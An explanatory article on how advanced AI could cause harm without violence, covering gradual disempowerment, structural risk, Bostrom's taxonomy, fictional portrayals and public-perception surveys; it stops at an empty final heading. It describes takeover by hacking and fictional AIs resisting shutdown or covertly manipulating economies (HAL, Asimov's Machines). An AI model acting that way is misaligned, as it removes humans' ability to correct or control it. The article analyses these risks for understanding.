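# Non-violent failure modes of advanced AI

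## What is a non-violent AI failure?

A non-violent AI failure is serious harm that artificial intelligence causes without physical attack. The harm comes through markets, institutions, information or people's dependence on machines, and it can happen while each AI system does roughly what somebody built it or paid for it to do. "Non-violent" describes only how the harm happens, so such a failure can still kill people.

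*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical violent AI failure for people who hear that AI could end humanity and ask how. Rival states replace their soldiers with tens of millions of drones and program their red lines into the fleets' software. A border violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange escalates until almost everyone is dead.

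The other case is set in an invented country, rich and peaceful, a few decades from now. Automated agencies assess taxes, pay benefits and license businesses, cheaply and well enough that incomes rise and few people complain. A new minister wants to change how the disability agency treats part-time workers, and she has the legal power to order it. But she and the next minister both give up, because none of their officials knows where the rule is in the system, the contractor who could look for it relies on the same system to search, and a shutdown would stop every payment in the country.

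Calling this second case a failure requires an argument, because people often delegate decisions and take them back when it suits them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) places the danger at the point where people permanently lose any realistic way to challenge decisions, revise objectives or change the arrangement. People can still hold formal authority after that point, like the minister who still signs orders.

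Neither case describes the situation in 2026. Researchers now assess AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps with limited supervision) on planning, tool use and long tasks, but an observer can infer little from an agent's skill about how much freedom its owners have given it. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) caution that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never arise.

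### Means, pace, cause and outcome

In a "Terminator scenario", named after the films in which machines hunt down human survivors, machines use force, strike suddenly, act on their own aims, and threaten humanity with extinction. Any one of these four features can change without the others changing.

Specialists have similar trouble defining "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions and found that they differ in several ways and could cover quite different outcomes. It also searched defence, aviation and nuclear safety for a definition to borrow, but this did not settle the question.

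An AI failure can be non-violent in its means. Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that a cyberattack can happen entirely in the digital domain and, in theory, without any human taking part. If an AI system broke into a country's banks, ministries and phone networks over one weekend and locked everyone else out, that would be a takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control against human wishes. It would be sudden, but no shot would be fired. People could attempt something similar using AI. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could seize power, lists strategic planning and cyber offence alongside weapons development as the critical skills.

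The line between violent and non-violent failures is blurry. The Stuxnet worm of 2010, which Chin uses as a precedent, reportedly wrecked 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Using code to cause physical damage is close to violence, while changing who can approve a payment is not.

Pace can be measured, but a single failure can be both fast and slow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow. Gradual disempowerment, a stepwise loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, is at the slow end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts it with the sudden takeovers of older accounts. The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 had both speeds. One large sell order set off further selling by high-frequency trading programs, and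 the leading US stock indices fell and recovered in under half an hour, temporarily losing almost $1 trillion of market value. The crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. For that reason, Chin treats it as a precedent for *gradual* loss of control.

The cause of a non-violent failure may lie in an AI system, in a person who misuses one, or in the incentives around both. The central term is alignment, the degree to which a system produces what the people it should serve want. Engineers mostly use the word for AI, but it applies equally well to institutions. A school is badly aligned if its pupils pass exams but learn little. The exam mark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Schools, companies and AI developers all need proxies for goals such as learning or helpfulness. Problems start when a person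 or program optimizes hard for the proxy without getting closer to the goal.

Misuse doesn't require misalignment, since a system can work as designed for a person who means harm. Incentives can do damage without misuse or misalignment. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "systemic risk" for threats that emerge as AI spreads through social and economic systems and that no single actor intended. Many of these involve an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the activity. In the textbook example, industrial chemicals in refrigerators thinned the ozone layer, which caused skin cancer, including in people who had neither made nor bought the refrigerators. A firm that replaces its staff with software might impose a similar cost on its town if the town loses the taxes that paid for its schools.

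The outcomes of AI failures range from a wrongly refused loan to human extinction. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, mostly to particular people or communities. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" only for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover. This includes extinction, but also a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, which people could in principle live through in good health.

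Sienicki and Sienicki split that idea into three endpoints: no living humans, a civilisation that can never rebuild, and surviving humans who have permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. Evidence for severe disruption does not establish any of the three, because each needs its own account of why people could not intervene, adapt or recover. Their bookkeeping makes a further point. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E for any of the three endpoints, and Q for the chance that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then

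P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term would include the minister's country if its condition became permanent and spread far enough. Anyone who assesses AI risk by looking only for catastrophes treats that term as zero, perhaps without noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula, so the formula doesn't show how large the term is.

Critch and Tsimerman wrote a scenario to show that a slow decline could end in mass death without an attack or any intent to kill. Language models take over business correspondence, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Some jurisdictions grant robots legal rights, and by 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They become the main producers and consumers, which leaves humans a minority in the market and then among voters. In more and more regions, farmland earns more from solar panels than from crops. Food runs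 short, and pollution is toxic to people but harmless to machines. Within a few years after farming is abandoned, most of the remaining humans die, mainly from hunger.

This story is thin evidence. It gives dates but no probabilities, and several of its steps, such as robots having the vote, would each need a separate defence. It also involves some force, because the machines kill humans who revolt. It shows only that there is no contradiction in an extinction that nobody intends and that works mainly through prices. Critch and Tsimerman left out extinction through falling birth rates because nobody gets killed in it, although that would be the least violent route.

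Set beside each other, the cases share no fixed pattern.

| Case | Means | Pace | Cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone war | Physical force | Slow build-up, rapid escalation | Rivalry between states, automated red lines | Almost everyone dead |
| Abandoned farmland | Mostly hunger and pollution | Years | Profit, with no intent to kill | Almost everyone dead |
| Takeover by hacking | Digital intrusion | Days | Misaligned system or human misuser | Loss of control, possibly permanent |
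| The minister's country | Delegation and dependence | Decades | Savings and convenience | Loss of influence, possibly permanent |
| Crash of May 2010 | Automated trades | Years of build-up, minutes of harm | Trading programs reacting to one another | Recoverable loss |

Chin's comparison gives some reason to doubt that the features vary so freely. In it, sudden loss of control involves a single capable AI whose actions lead directly to the disaster, while gradual loss involves many systems, no intent, and effects that feed back on one another. This fairly describes the scenarios people usually discuss. But the 2010 crash was quick and involved many programs, and one company's system could in principle gain its hold on an economy slowly. Some combinations are surely more likely than others, but an observer still cannot infer a failure's cause from its speed, or its death toll from the absence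 of weapons.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The idea that a disaster could permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone is older than the current worry about AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition allows for non-violent cases. Bostrom sorted these risks into four groups.

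A bang is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. Bostrom listed bangs roughly in order of how probable he thought they were, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. His example of such a superintelligence is a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem. Without malice toward anyone, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

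In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into what Bostrom called posthumanity, a civilisation far beyond present human limits. Exhausted resources could cause a crunch, or a world government stable enough to stop technological progress permanently, for which he cited Huxley's *Brave New World*. He thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

A shriek is a future in which posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For example, a superintelligence might take over and carry out the faulty goals its makers gave it. Or a small group in control of the first superintelligence might impose its own values on everyone else.

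A whimper is a slower process in which an advanced civilisation evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have almost disappeared. In one version, replicators race to colonise space, and the winners are those that use all their resources to send out more colonisers, leaving nothing for any other purpose. Bostrom considered the evolutionary whimper a weighty concern even though it might take a very long time, because early choices could start a process that nobody can later stop.

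Bostrom lists superintelligence with bad goals under both bangs and shrieks, which differ in whether anyone remains afterwards. His categories don't depend on the cause of a catastrophe or the means by which it happens. He classed conquest by hostile aliens as a whimper only because conquering a civilisation spread across space would take a long time, so a whimper can involve any degree of violence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later used "whimper" more narrowly, for a slow slide as machines pursue what people can measure.

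The classification also depends heavily on the word "desirable", since people who disagree about what a good future contains will disagree about which futures are shrieks. Bostrom acknowledged this. His later paper *Existential Risk* offered an improved classification and added the word to the definition of existential risk, which now included the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development".

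### Accident, misuse and structure

Bostrom's groups classify disasters by how they end, but prevention depends more on how they begin. By the late 2010s, most discussions of AI traced harm to either accidents or misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they act from malice, as with a faked video meant to disrupt an election. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a third class, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment around a technology and requires neither a malfunction nor a malicious user.

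Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the categories of accident and misuse both focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the engineer who made a mistake or the person who meant harm. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous products and punishment for culprits, although much of the chain lies further back. They used the First World War as an illustration. Europe's railways ran on interlocking timetables, which forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. On one prominent reading, this helped to cause and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged, but the example illustrates their point even if that reading is wrong.

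They also offered a rough test, which is to consider how much the danger would have dropped if one person had behaved differently, for example if an engineer had been more careful or a would-be criminal had lacked access. Accident or misuse describes the problem well if the danger would have dropped a good deal. If it would have stayed about the same, the problem is structural, and it makes more sense to ask how conditions became so dangerous than what triggered the harm.

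The influence runs in two directions. In one, AI can change the circumstances in which people make decisions. For example, better tracking of missiles and submarines might convince a government that its nuclear forces would not survive a first strike, which would pressure even a defensively minded leader to escalate early in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is. They placed monopoly, worker displacement and the erosion of privacy in the same category.

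Existing pressures can also shape AI. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, and investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but better software for recognising pedestrians would not have addressed the disabled brake or the pressures that led engineers to disable it.

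The Uber case also shows that the three classes don't cover every failure cleanly. The engineers disabled the brake on purpose, so "accident" is an odd word for it, but they wished nobody harm, so it wasn't "misuse" in the plain sense. Negligence of this sort came up in the comments on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk). One commenter read the post as saying that much of the danger, perhaps most of it, comes from negligent events that nobody intends and that neither word fits. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people do assign blame for accidents with products, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. This is a real drawback of the term, because a company under competitive pressure still chooses what to switch off,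 and a structural explanation can be used to excuse that choice.

So the three classes are more useful as questions to ask about every case than as categories. The problem in the minister's country is clearly structural, because anyone who replaced her, her officials or the contractor would face the same system. Much the same is true of the drone war, where a single leader who loosened the red lines would look weak at home without changing the other side's fleet. Structural risk therefore covers more than non-violent failure, and the example that Zwetsloot and Dafoe worked out most fully ends in nuclear war.

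## Why do stories about dangerous machines centre on physical violence?

Stories about intelligent machines are far older than computers, and many of the machines in them are harmless. In Homer's *Iliad*, from roughly the eighth century BCE, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak, and who serve him faithfully. Greek legend also says he made Talos, a bronze giant that patrolled Crete's shores and threw boulders at invaders. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) calls Talos the first "killer robot". The killer machine became the usual picture of AI gone wrong. According to *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), most shows about AI failure follow the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a huge AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity.

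The claim that these stories centre on physical violence is an impression, but Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) came closer to measuring it in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*. They collected the synopses of 113 films about AI and used software that groups passages by the words that tend to occur together. The largest group held 27% of the sorted text. Its typical words include "shoot", "gun" and "run", and most of it comes from the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The next largest, at 22%, is mainly *Star Wars*, where people and machines fight on the same side. Two groups that present AI as a system, either as rules that govern people or as part of the state, held 12% and 8%. These are shares of text, so films with longer synopses count for more, and a franchise counts again with every sequel. Still, about half of the sorted text is full of combat vocabulary.

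### Machines that kill

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. Čapek's robots are biological workers that a company manufactures and sells as cheap labour. They come to see humans as idle parasites, revolt, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he still works with his hands. People remember the massacre, but humanity is already dying out before the revolt because women stop having children once robots do all the work.

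In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft and keeps the purpose of the mission secret from the two astronauts who are awake. HAL has no army and no body apart from the ship. After it learns that the astronauts plan to disconnect it, it acts to protect itself and the mission. It kills one of them, kills their sleeping colleagues by shutting off life support, and refuses to let the survivor back into the ship.

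In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a supercomputer, Colossus, control of its nuclear missiles because it expects a machine to react faster and more calmly than a president. Colossus links up with a Soviet counterpart and fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection. It then uses the threat of nuclear attack to imprison humanity, with the goal of ending human conflict.

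In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet sees people as a threat to its existence and starts a nuclear war. When the survivors begin to win, it sends a humanoid killer back in time to murder their leader's mother.

*The Matrix* (1999) opens after the machines have won. They use human bodies for energy and occupy human minds with a simulation of ordinary life, while armed programs hunt the few people who have escaped. Peiro and colleagues point out that the simulation can be read as a bureaucracy, an order that people accept because it runs on established rules. Most of its inhabitants never encounter violence. They go to work and pay rent, and they have no say over their world because they don't know that machines control it.

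The machines in these five works have very different motives (resentment, secrecy, peace, self-preservation and fuel), but their violence is much the same. At least three of the works also contain a non-violent failure that could have been the main story. Čapek's humans lose their reason to have children, the government in *Colossus* hands over a decision and cannot take it back, and the people in *The Matrix* mistake captivity for normal life.

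### Machines that look after people

Other writers did make that the main story, some of them early on. In E.M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, published in 1909, eleven years before *R.U.R.*, people live underground, each alone in a room, and a single Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. They come to worship it. Nobody understands all of it any more, so when the repair equipment begins to fail, people complain for a while and then get used to the bad air. One day the Machine stops, and everyone who depends on it dies. The minister's country depends on its system in much the same way.

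In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in a small town with orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over the work and remove anything that could hurt someone, including kitchen knives. They also operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy. The surgery is violent, even if the robots intend it as care, but most of the damage comes earlier, as the townspeople run out of things they are allowed to do.

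Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is the least violent of these stories. Four Machines plan the world's economy, and war has ended. Officials notice small faults, such as a surplus of steel or a delay on a canal. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines cause these faults on purpose so that their political opponents lose jobs and influence. The Machines reason that humanity needs them, so protecting themselves counts as protecting people. Nobody suffers anything worse than a demotion, but humans have permanently lost control of their economy. Calvin thinks this may be good news. The story resembles gradual disempowerment, except that Asimov's Machines take control knowingly, which researchers' versions don't require.

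In the children's film *WALL-E* (2008), a small robot compacts rubbish on an Earth that people abandoned centuries ago because of pollution. Their descendants live on a starship where machines carry, feed and entertain them, and they can barely walk.

A 2018 post from Oxford University Press quotes 1940s newspaper coverage of the first computers, which predicted that thinking machines would make many essential workers redundant and leave humans as "moronic button-pushers" under an aristocracy of super-minds. The press also compared computers to weapons. When Alan Turing's colleagues displayed a pilot version of his ACE computer, newspapers found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb.

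Writers had other plots available, and in some places they used them more. A review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Royal Society contrasts Western stories, dominated by hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator, with Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines more often appear as a friend or a tool. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) gives the example of Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) scores 115 fictional AI systems, selected with Japanese critics and a writer, on nine features and finds four broad types, including human-like characters and infrastructure. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the infrastructure type as AI with little human appearance that does jobs such as managing facilities, which is roughly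 what Forster imagined. Osawa and colleagues chose their examples partly for diversity, so the study gives a sense of the range of fictional AI but is weak evidence of how common each type is.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, 2019) is the best-known attempt to map this range. It surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

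| Hope | Fear | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity | Their identity | *RoboCop* |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence | Their usefulness | *WALL-E* |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils desires | Alienation | Their need for one another | *The Machine Stops* |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising | Their power over the machine | *Colossus* |

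Control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. A machine that does all the work is welcome while people can decide what it does and what they do instead, but it starts to look like a threat when they cannot. Only the fourth fear, uprising, is about machines turning against people, and the other three can come true even if every machine is obedient.

This supports the idea that non-violent fears are an established part of thinking about AI, but it doesn't show how common they are. If 290 of the 300 works had been about robot uprisings, the remaining ten could still have supplied the other three fears. One work can also contain several of these fears. *RoboCop* is a very violent film, and it is also about a murdered policeman who gets a longer life as a machine but loses most of himself in the process.

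Control, or the loss of it, is also a recurring motif in the dialogue of films about AI, according to an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles reported in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a synthesis of four expert workshops in 2017 and 2018. If losing control is the underlying fear, violence may be the easiest way to show it on screen, because someone who has lost control of a benefits system, for example, looks like any other office worker.

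### Drama, money and bodies

A story usually needs an opponent and a climax, and a machine that attacks people supplies both. The minister's country has neither, because its officials mean well and no single scene could end the trouble. Violent machines also entertain audiences. Beth Singler, interviewed in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls dystopia "the big problem with AI in fiction" and adds that it can be fun.

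AI stories themselves provide some evidence for this. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall the key decisions that machines make in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and write rules of conduct based on them. Some of the rules were slanted towards conflict. The rule from *R.U.R.* forbids a robot to start violence against humans except in immediate self-defence, which is a large exception. Sermanet and colleagues expected this slant because science fiction often revolves around conflict. In a sample judged by people, only 21% of the fictional machines' decisions matched what the judges wanted.

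That figure may be unreliable because the model listed works in which a machine made an ethical or unethical choice, which favours dramatic moments, and because it worked from memory. It got Skynet's motive wrong, for instance, describing the nuclear strike as a way to preserve the planet. But the low score makes sense if writers need machines to choose badly. 2001: A Space Odyssey, for example, would have lost its best-known scene if HAL had opened the door and explained itself.

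The commercial version of the argument relies on research about films in general, not films about AI. *Victim or Perpetrator?* (2020), a study of violent characters in film scripts, cites earlier work suggesting that violence can raise profits and help a film sell in many countries. It may also make a film more exciting, because viewers feel greater relief when a dangerous plot ends well. Peiro and colleagues make a related point about their own subject, that many films emphasise spectacular effects over deeper reflection on how people and technology interact. This is their critical judgement, which their word counts don't test.

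Asimov's 1950 book *I, Robot* ends with "The Evitable Conflict", in which machines quietly manage humanity for its own good. In the 2004 film of the same name, the computer VIKI has much the same aim but pursues it by force, using robots that confine people to their homes and attack those who resist. The comparison is rough because the film grew out of a script that originally had nothing to do with Asimov. *WALL-E* is perhaps more telling, because its makers plainly wanted to tell a gentle story about dependence. They still gave the starship an autopilot that follows an old order never to return to Earth, and the captain has to fight it for control of the ship.

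Stories need conflict, but it doesn't have to be violent. The film *Her* (2013), in which virtual assistants form intimate relationships with large numbers of people, is a love story, and "The Evitable Conflict" consists mostly of interviews with officials. The need for drama therefore doesn't fully explain why fictional machines kill, though it does explain why they become opponents.

Film also has a practical need for something to show. The Royal Society's synthesis gives three reasons why fictional machines so often look human. People treat themselves as the model of an intelligent being. They imagine machines doing human jobs, so they picture metal versions of the workers. And visual storytelling needs bodies, which are easiest to provide by hiring actors. The robots in the television series *Westworld* are easy to identify with because human actors play them.

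This explanation is directly about AI stories, but it rests on the judgement of the workshop experts rather than a measured comparison. It fits the examples above fairly well, since four of the five violent stories are films and three of the four gentler ones are prose, where a writer can describe an economy in a paragraph. However, these works are hand-picked, and a robot with a body need not be violent. C-3PO in *Star Wars* translates, and Doraemon helps. HAL and Colossus also kill without a humanoid body. The need for a body probably explains why AI as infrastructure is hard to film better than it explains why fictional robots are violent.

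### An inherited revolt

Stories about creations revolting against their makers were already old when computers arrived. In Jewish folklore, a human brings a golem to life and commands it, but in many of the stories it escapes control. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature kills its maker's family and friends in revenge for having been made. Čapek's *R.U.R.* moved the revolt into a factory and made it a labour dispute. His word "robot" comes from the Czech for forced labour, so the name already suggested a slave uprising. The Royal Society's synthesis traces the same plot from *R.U.R.* to the *Terminator* films and *Westworld*.

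Asimov's work is good evidence that writers knew they were repeating a cliché, because he recognised it and deliberately avoided it. He called the fear of rebellious creations the "Frankenstein complex" and invented his Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, partly in response. As Osawa and colleagues stress, the laws are a narrative device, and most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about robots whose behaviour the laws alone don't predict. By the time he wrote "The Evitable Conflict", Asimov was looking for a different way for machines to take over.

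Of the five explanations, this one has the most direct support, because anyone can read the works and compare the plots. It also helps explain why Western and Japanese fiction differ, which would be hard to explain by universal human psychology. Some versions go further than the evidence. Adams, Rottinghaus and Wallace (2016) use Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow myth", a story that expresses fears a society suppresses. They read *Frankenstein* this way and find a similar warning in *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. But the similarity could come from screenwriters copying one another rather than from suppressed fear.

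The inherited plot fits *R.U.R.* exactly but fits HAL poorly, because HAL has no grievance about being a servant and kills to protect the mission it was given. This difference matters for how people understand research on AI risk. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) criticises popular films for tying the idea of a technological singularity, an abrupt leap in machine intelligence, to a version of the golem tale with armies of hostile robots. Serious writers on the subject worry more about indifferent AI, such as Bostrom's calculating machine.

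### Attention and stock pictures

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) described a quality of hazards he called dread, which combines a feeling of lacking control with catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. Hazards that score high on dread, such as nuclear power, frighten people more than their record of deaths would predict. *Availability* (1973), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, found that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Most participants thought that K appears more often as the first letter of English words than as the third. It is more common as the third, but words that begin with K are easier to recall.

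Both findings could help explain the focus on violence, since a robot with a gun is easy to picture and deadly, while a slow loss of influence is hard to picture and may never kill anyone. But this is an inference from general psychology, because neither study looked at stories about machines. Dread is also an imperfect fit. People dread nuclear power stations, which don't attack anyone, so dread doesn't explain why the machines in stories do. Slovic's definition of dread includes feeling a lack of control, which applies just as well to Forster's Machine.

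The availability explanation has a different weakness, which is that it is circular. It might explain why someone who has seen *The Terminator* thinks of killer robots when the news mentions AI, but it cannot explain why the film was violent to begin with. Some officials' public statements do fit the idea that the film shapes how people think about AI. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) recalls that in 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, took a quick example from the film when he discussed armed autonomous machines under the name "Terminator conundrum". Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test separately whether such images change what the wider public fears.

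Newspapers may help to keep the violent robot easy to recall. A story about software gives an editor nothing obvious to photograph, and a robot picture from an image library is a quick solution. This explanation has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) analysed 1,682 headlines about AI from ten European and American newspapers, but for pictures it relies on earlier work by Alberto Romele, which it cites for the claim that the habit of presenting AI as human-like extends to the images that illustrate AI stories. A human-like robot in such an image may be doing something harmless, such as shaking hands. XR Stories' *Expert views about missing AI narratives* gives another example of the media presenting AI as embodied and gendered, the press coverage of Ai-Da, a humanoid robot artist that appeared before the House of Lords in October 2022. Ai-Da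 gave newspapers a robot to photograph, but nobody was afraid of it.

The headlines give mixed support to the idea that the press uses fear to attract readers. The ten papers ran 273 headlines about AI in the six months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 1,409 in the six months after. Negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%. But an index of "AI anxiety", built from features such as clickbait and wording that treats AI as an independent agent, rose sharply only in the regional papers and fell by 7% in the national ones. Several earlier studies had found that news coverage of AI was mostly positive. Newspapers also had no need for pictures of AI until decades after Čapek's play showed robots killing almost everyone.

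## Do violent images of AI shape what people fear?

Many people who work on AI believe that Terminator imagery frightens the public. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, a pilot study, drew on interviews with ten researchers in the UK and eight in Canada. Nine of the UK participants and four of the Canadian participants said that public portrayals exaggerate the technology, and one complained that AI is often reported as though "it's from the films". Experts at the Royal Society's workshops worried that exaggerated fears and humanoid images could lead to misinformed debate and so affect research funding and regulation.

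Critics call this belief "Terminator Syndrome" and see it as an assumption that AI scientists and developers have never checked, and that could discourage them from talking to journalists and the public. To test part of it, the critics ran news text from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores writing as positive or negative, and found no support for the idea that coverage was negative. But the program scored only words, so a positively worded article illustrated with a Terminator would still have counted as positive.

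Other counts of news coverage mostly agree. Fast and Horvitz (2016) studied 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found more optimism than pessimism about AI, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown. In a master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) sorted 64 stories from three American newspapers and CNN, and found that 43 presented AI as social progress and 21 as science running out of control. Only nine mentioned a fictional AI, and five of those were among the 21. A later analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines had gloomier results. According to SuchScience, a site that summarises research, 39.7% were negative and about 11% were frightening, including some about lost jobs.

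None of this shows how readers react. For that, researchers have to ask them.

### What audiences have in mind

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal) surveyed 1,078 people chosen to represent the UK population. Of the 622 who explained in their own words what AI is, 156 mentioned robots. Only 14 mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Respondents then judged four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had found in stories about AI. The table gives the results for the fears.

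| Fear | What respondents read | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | People rely too much on machines, which replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Alienation | People come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Inhumanity | People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

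Uprising worried many people, but slightly fewer than obsolescence or alienation did. The wording for uprising doesn't mention violence, and would fit Skynet and Asimov's four economic planners equally well. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that the wording for obsolescence mixes lost jobs with lost relationships, so it overlaps with alienation.

Cave and colleagues found that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising story (39%, against 47% of better-off respondents). This surprised them because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI stories with the Terminator. The finding fits poorly with the idea that newspaper pictures spread the fear.

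*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) looked for a link between films and beliefs about AI. The researchers first showed clips from *Terminator 2* and other films to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. The participants talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. One participant thought an AI catastrophe was realistic, but expected a system that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to destroy everything by accident.

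In spring 2020 the same team surveyed 1,222 Americans. When asked which images of AI came to mind, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. When asked what AI can do, 624 said it could replace human jobs, 532 said it could run surveillance on people, and only 228 said it could take over the world. So more than twice as many people pictured killer robots as thought AI could take over the world.

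Nader and colleagues found that people who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They did find a weak link between that belief and how realistic people thought entertainment's portrayal of AI was. Of those who found it realistic, 24% (108 of 455) thought AI could take over, compared with 19% (33 of 175) of those who found it unrealistic. They report the link as statistically significant, but the difference between these two groups alone could be due to chance. Their test may also have included people who had no opinion about realism.

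Even a solid link would not show that films make people expect an AI takeover, because people who already expect one will find films about it more realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic were also much more optimistic about AI's future and less likely to think that it could take jobs. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that taking films seriously makes people afraid.

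An experiment can separate cause from correlation because participants are randomly assigned what they see. Obozintsev gave each of 176 American students one of four versions of a news article about software that reads emotions. One version described benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another described dangers, such as insurers raising fees for customers who seem depressed. The third included both, and the fourth included neither.

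The article about dangers didn't make students more worried or afraid, or change their view of how safe AI is. The only measurable effect was that students who read about both benefits and dangers felt more hopeful and enthusiastic. Most students, whichever version they had read, wrote about a threat to humanity when asked what AI brought to mind, with answers such as "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies".

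Obozintsev suggests that these associations may be too ingrained for one article to shift. That's possible, but nobody checked whether the students had read the article. They were also not a representative sample, and the article was about insurers and employers, not killer robots. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of violent images. A more direct test would be to give people the same article with and without a picture of an armed robot and compare their fears afterwards. None of these three studies did that.

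*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* draws on American surveys from 2024 and 2025 and finds that people's strongest concern about AI science is unintended consequences. This fits the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but this study, too, leaves the question of whether media exposure causes the concern to future work.

Violent films could even make AI seem less threatening. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study about health care, quotes a member of the public who probably first came across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thought it belonged to "a fantasy world". This is one person's recollection, but it shows that people can remember an image without believing it.

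### What people fear in 2026

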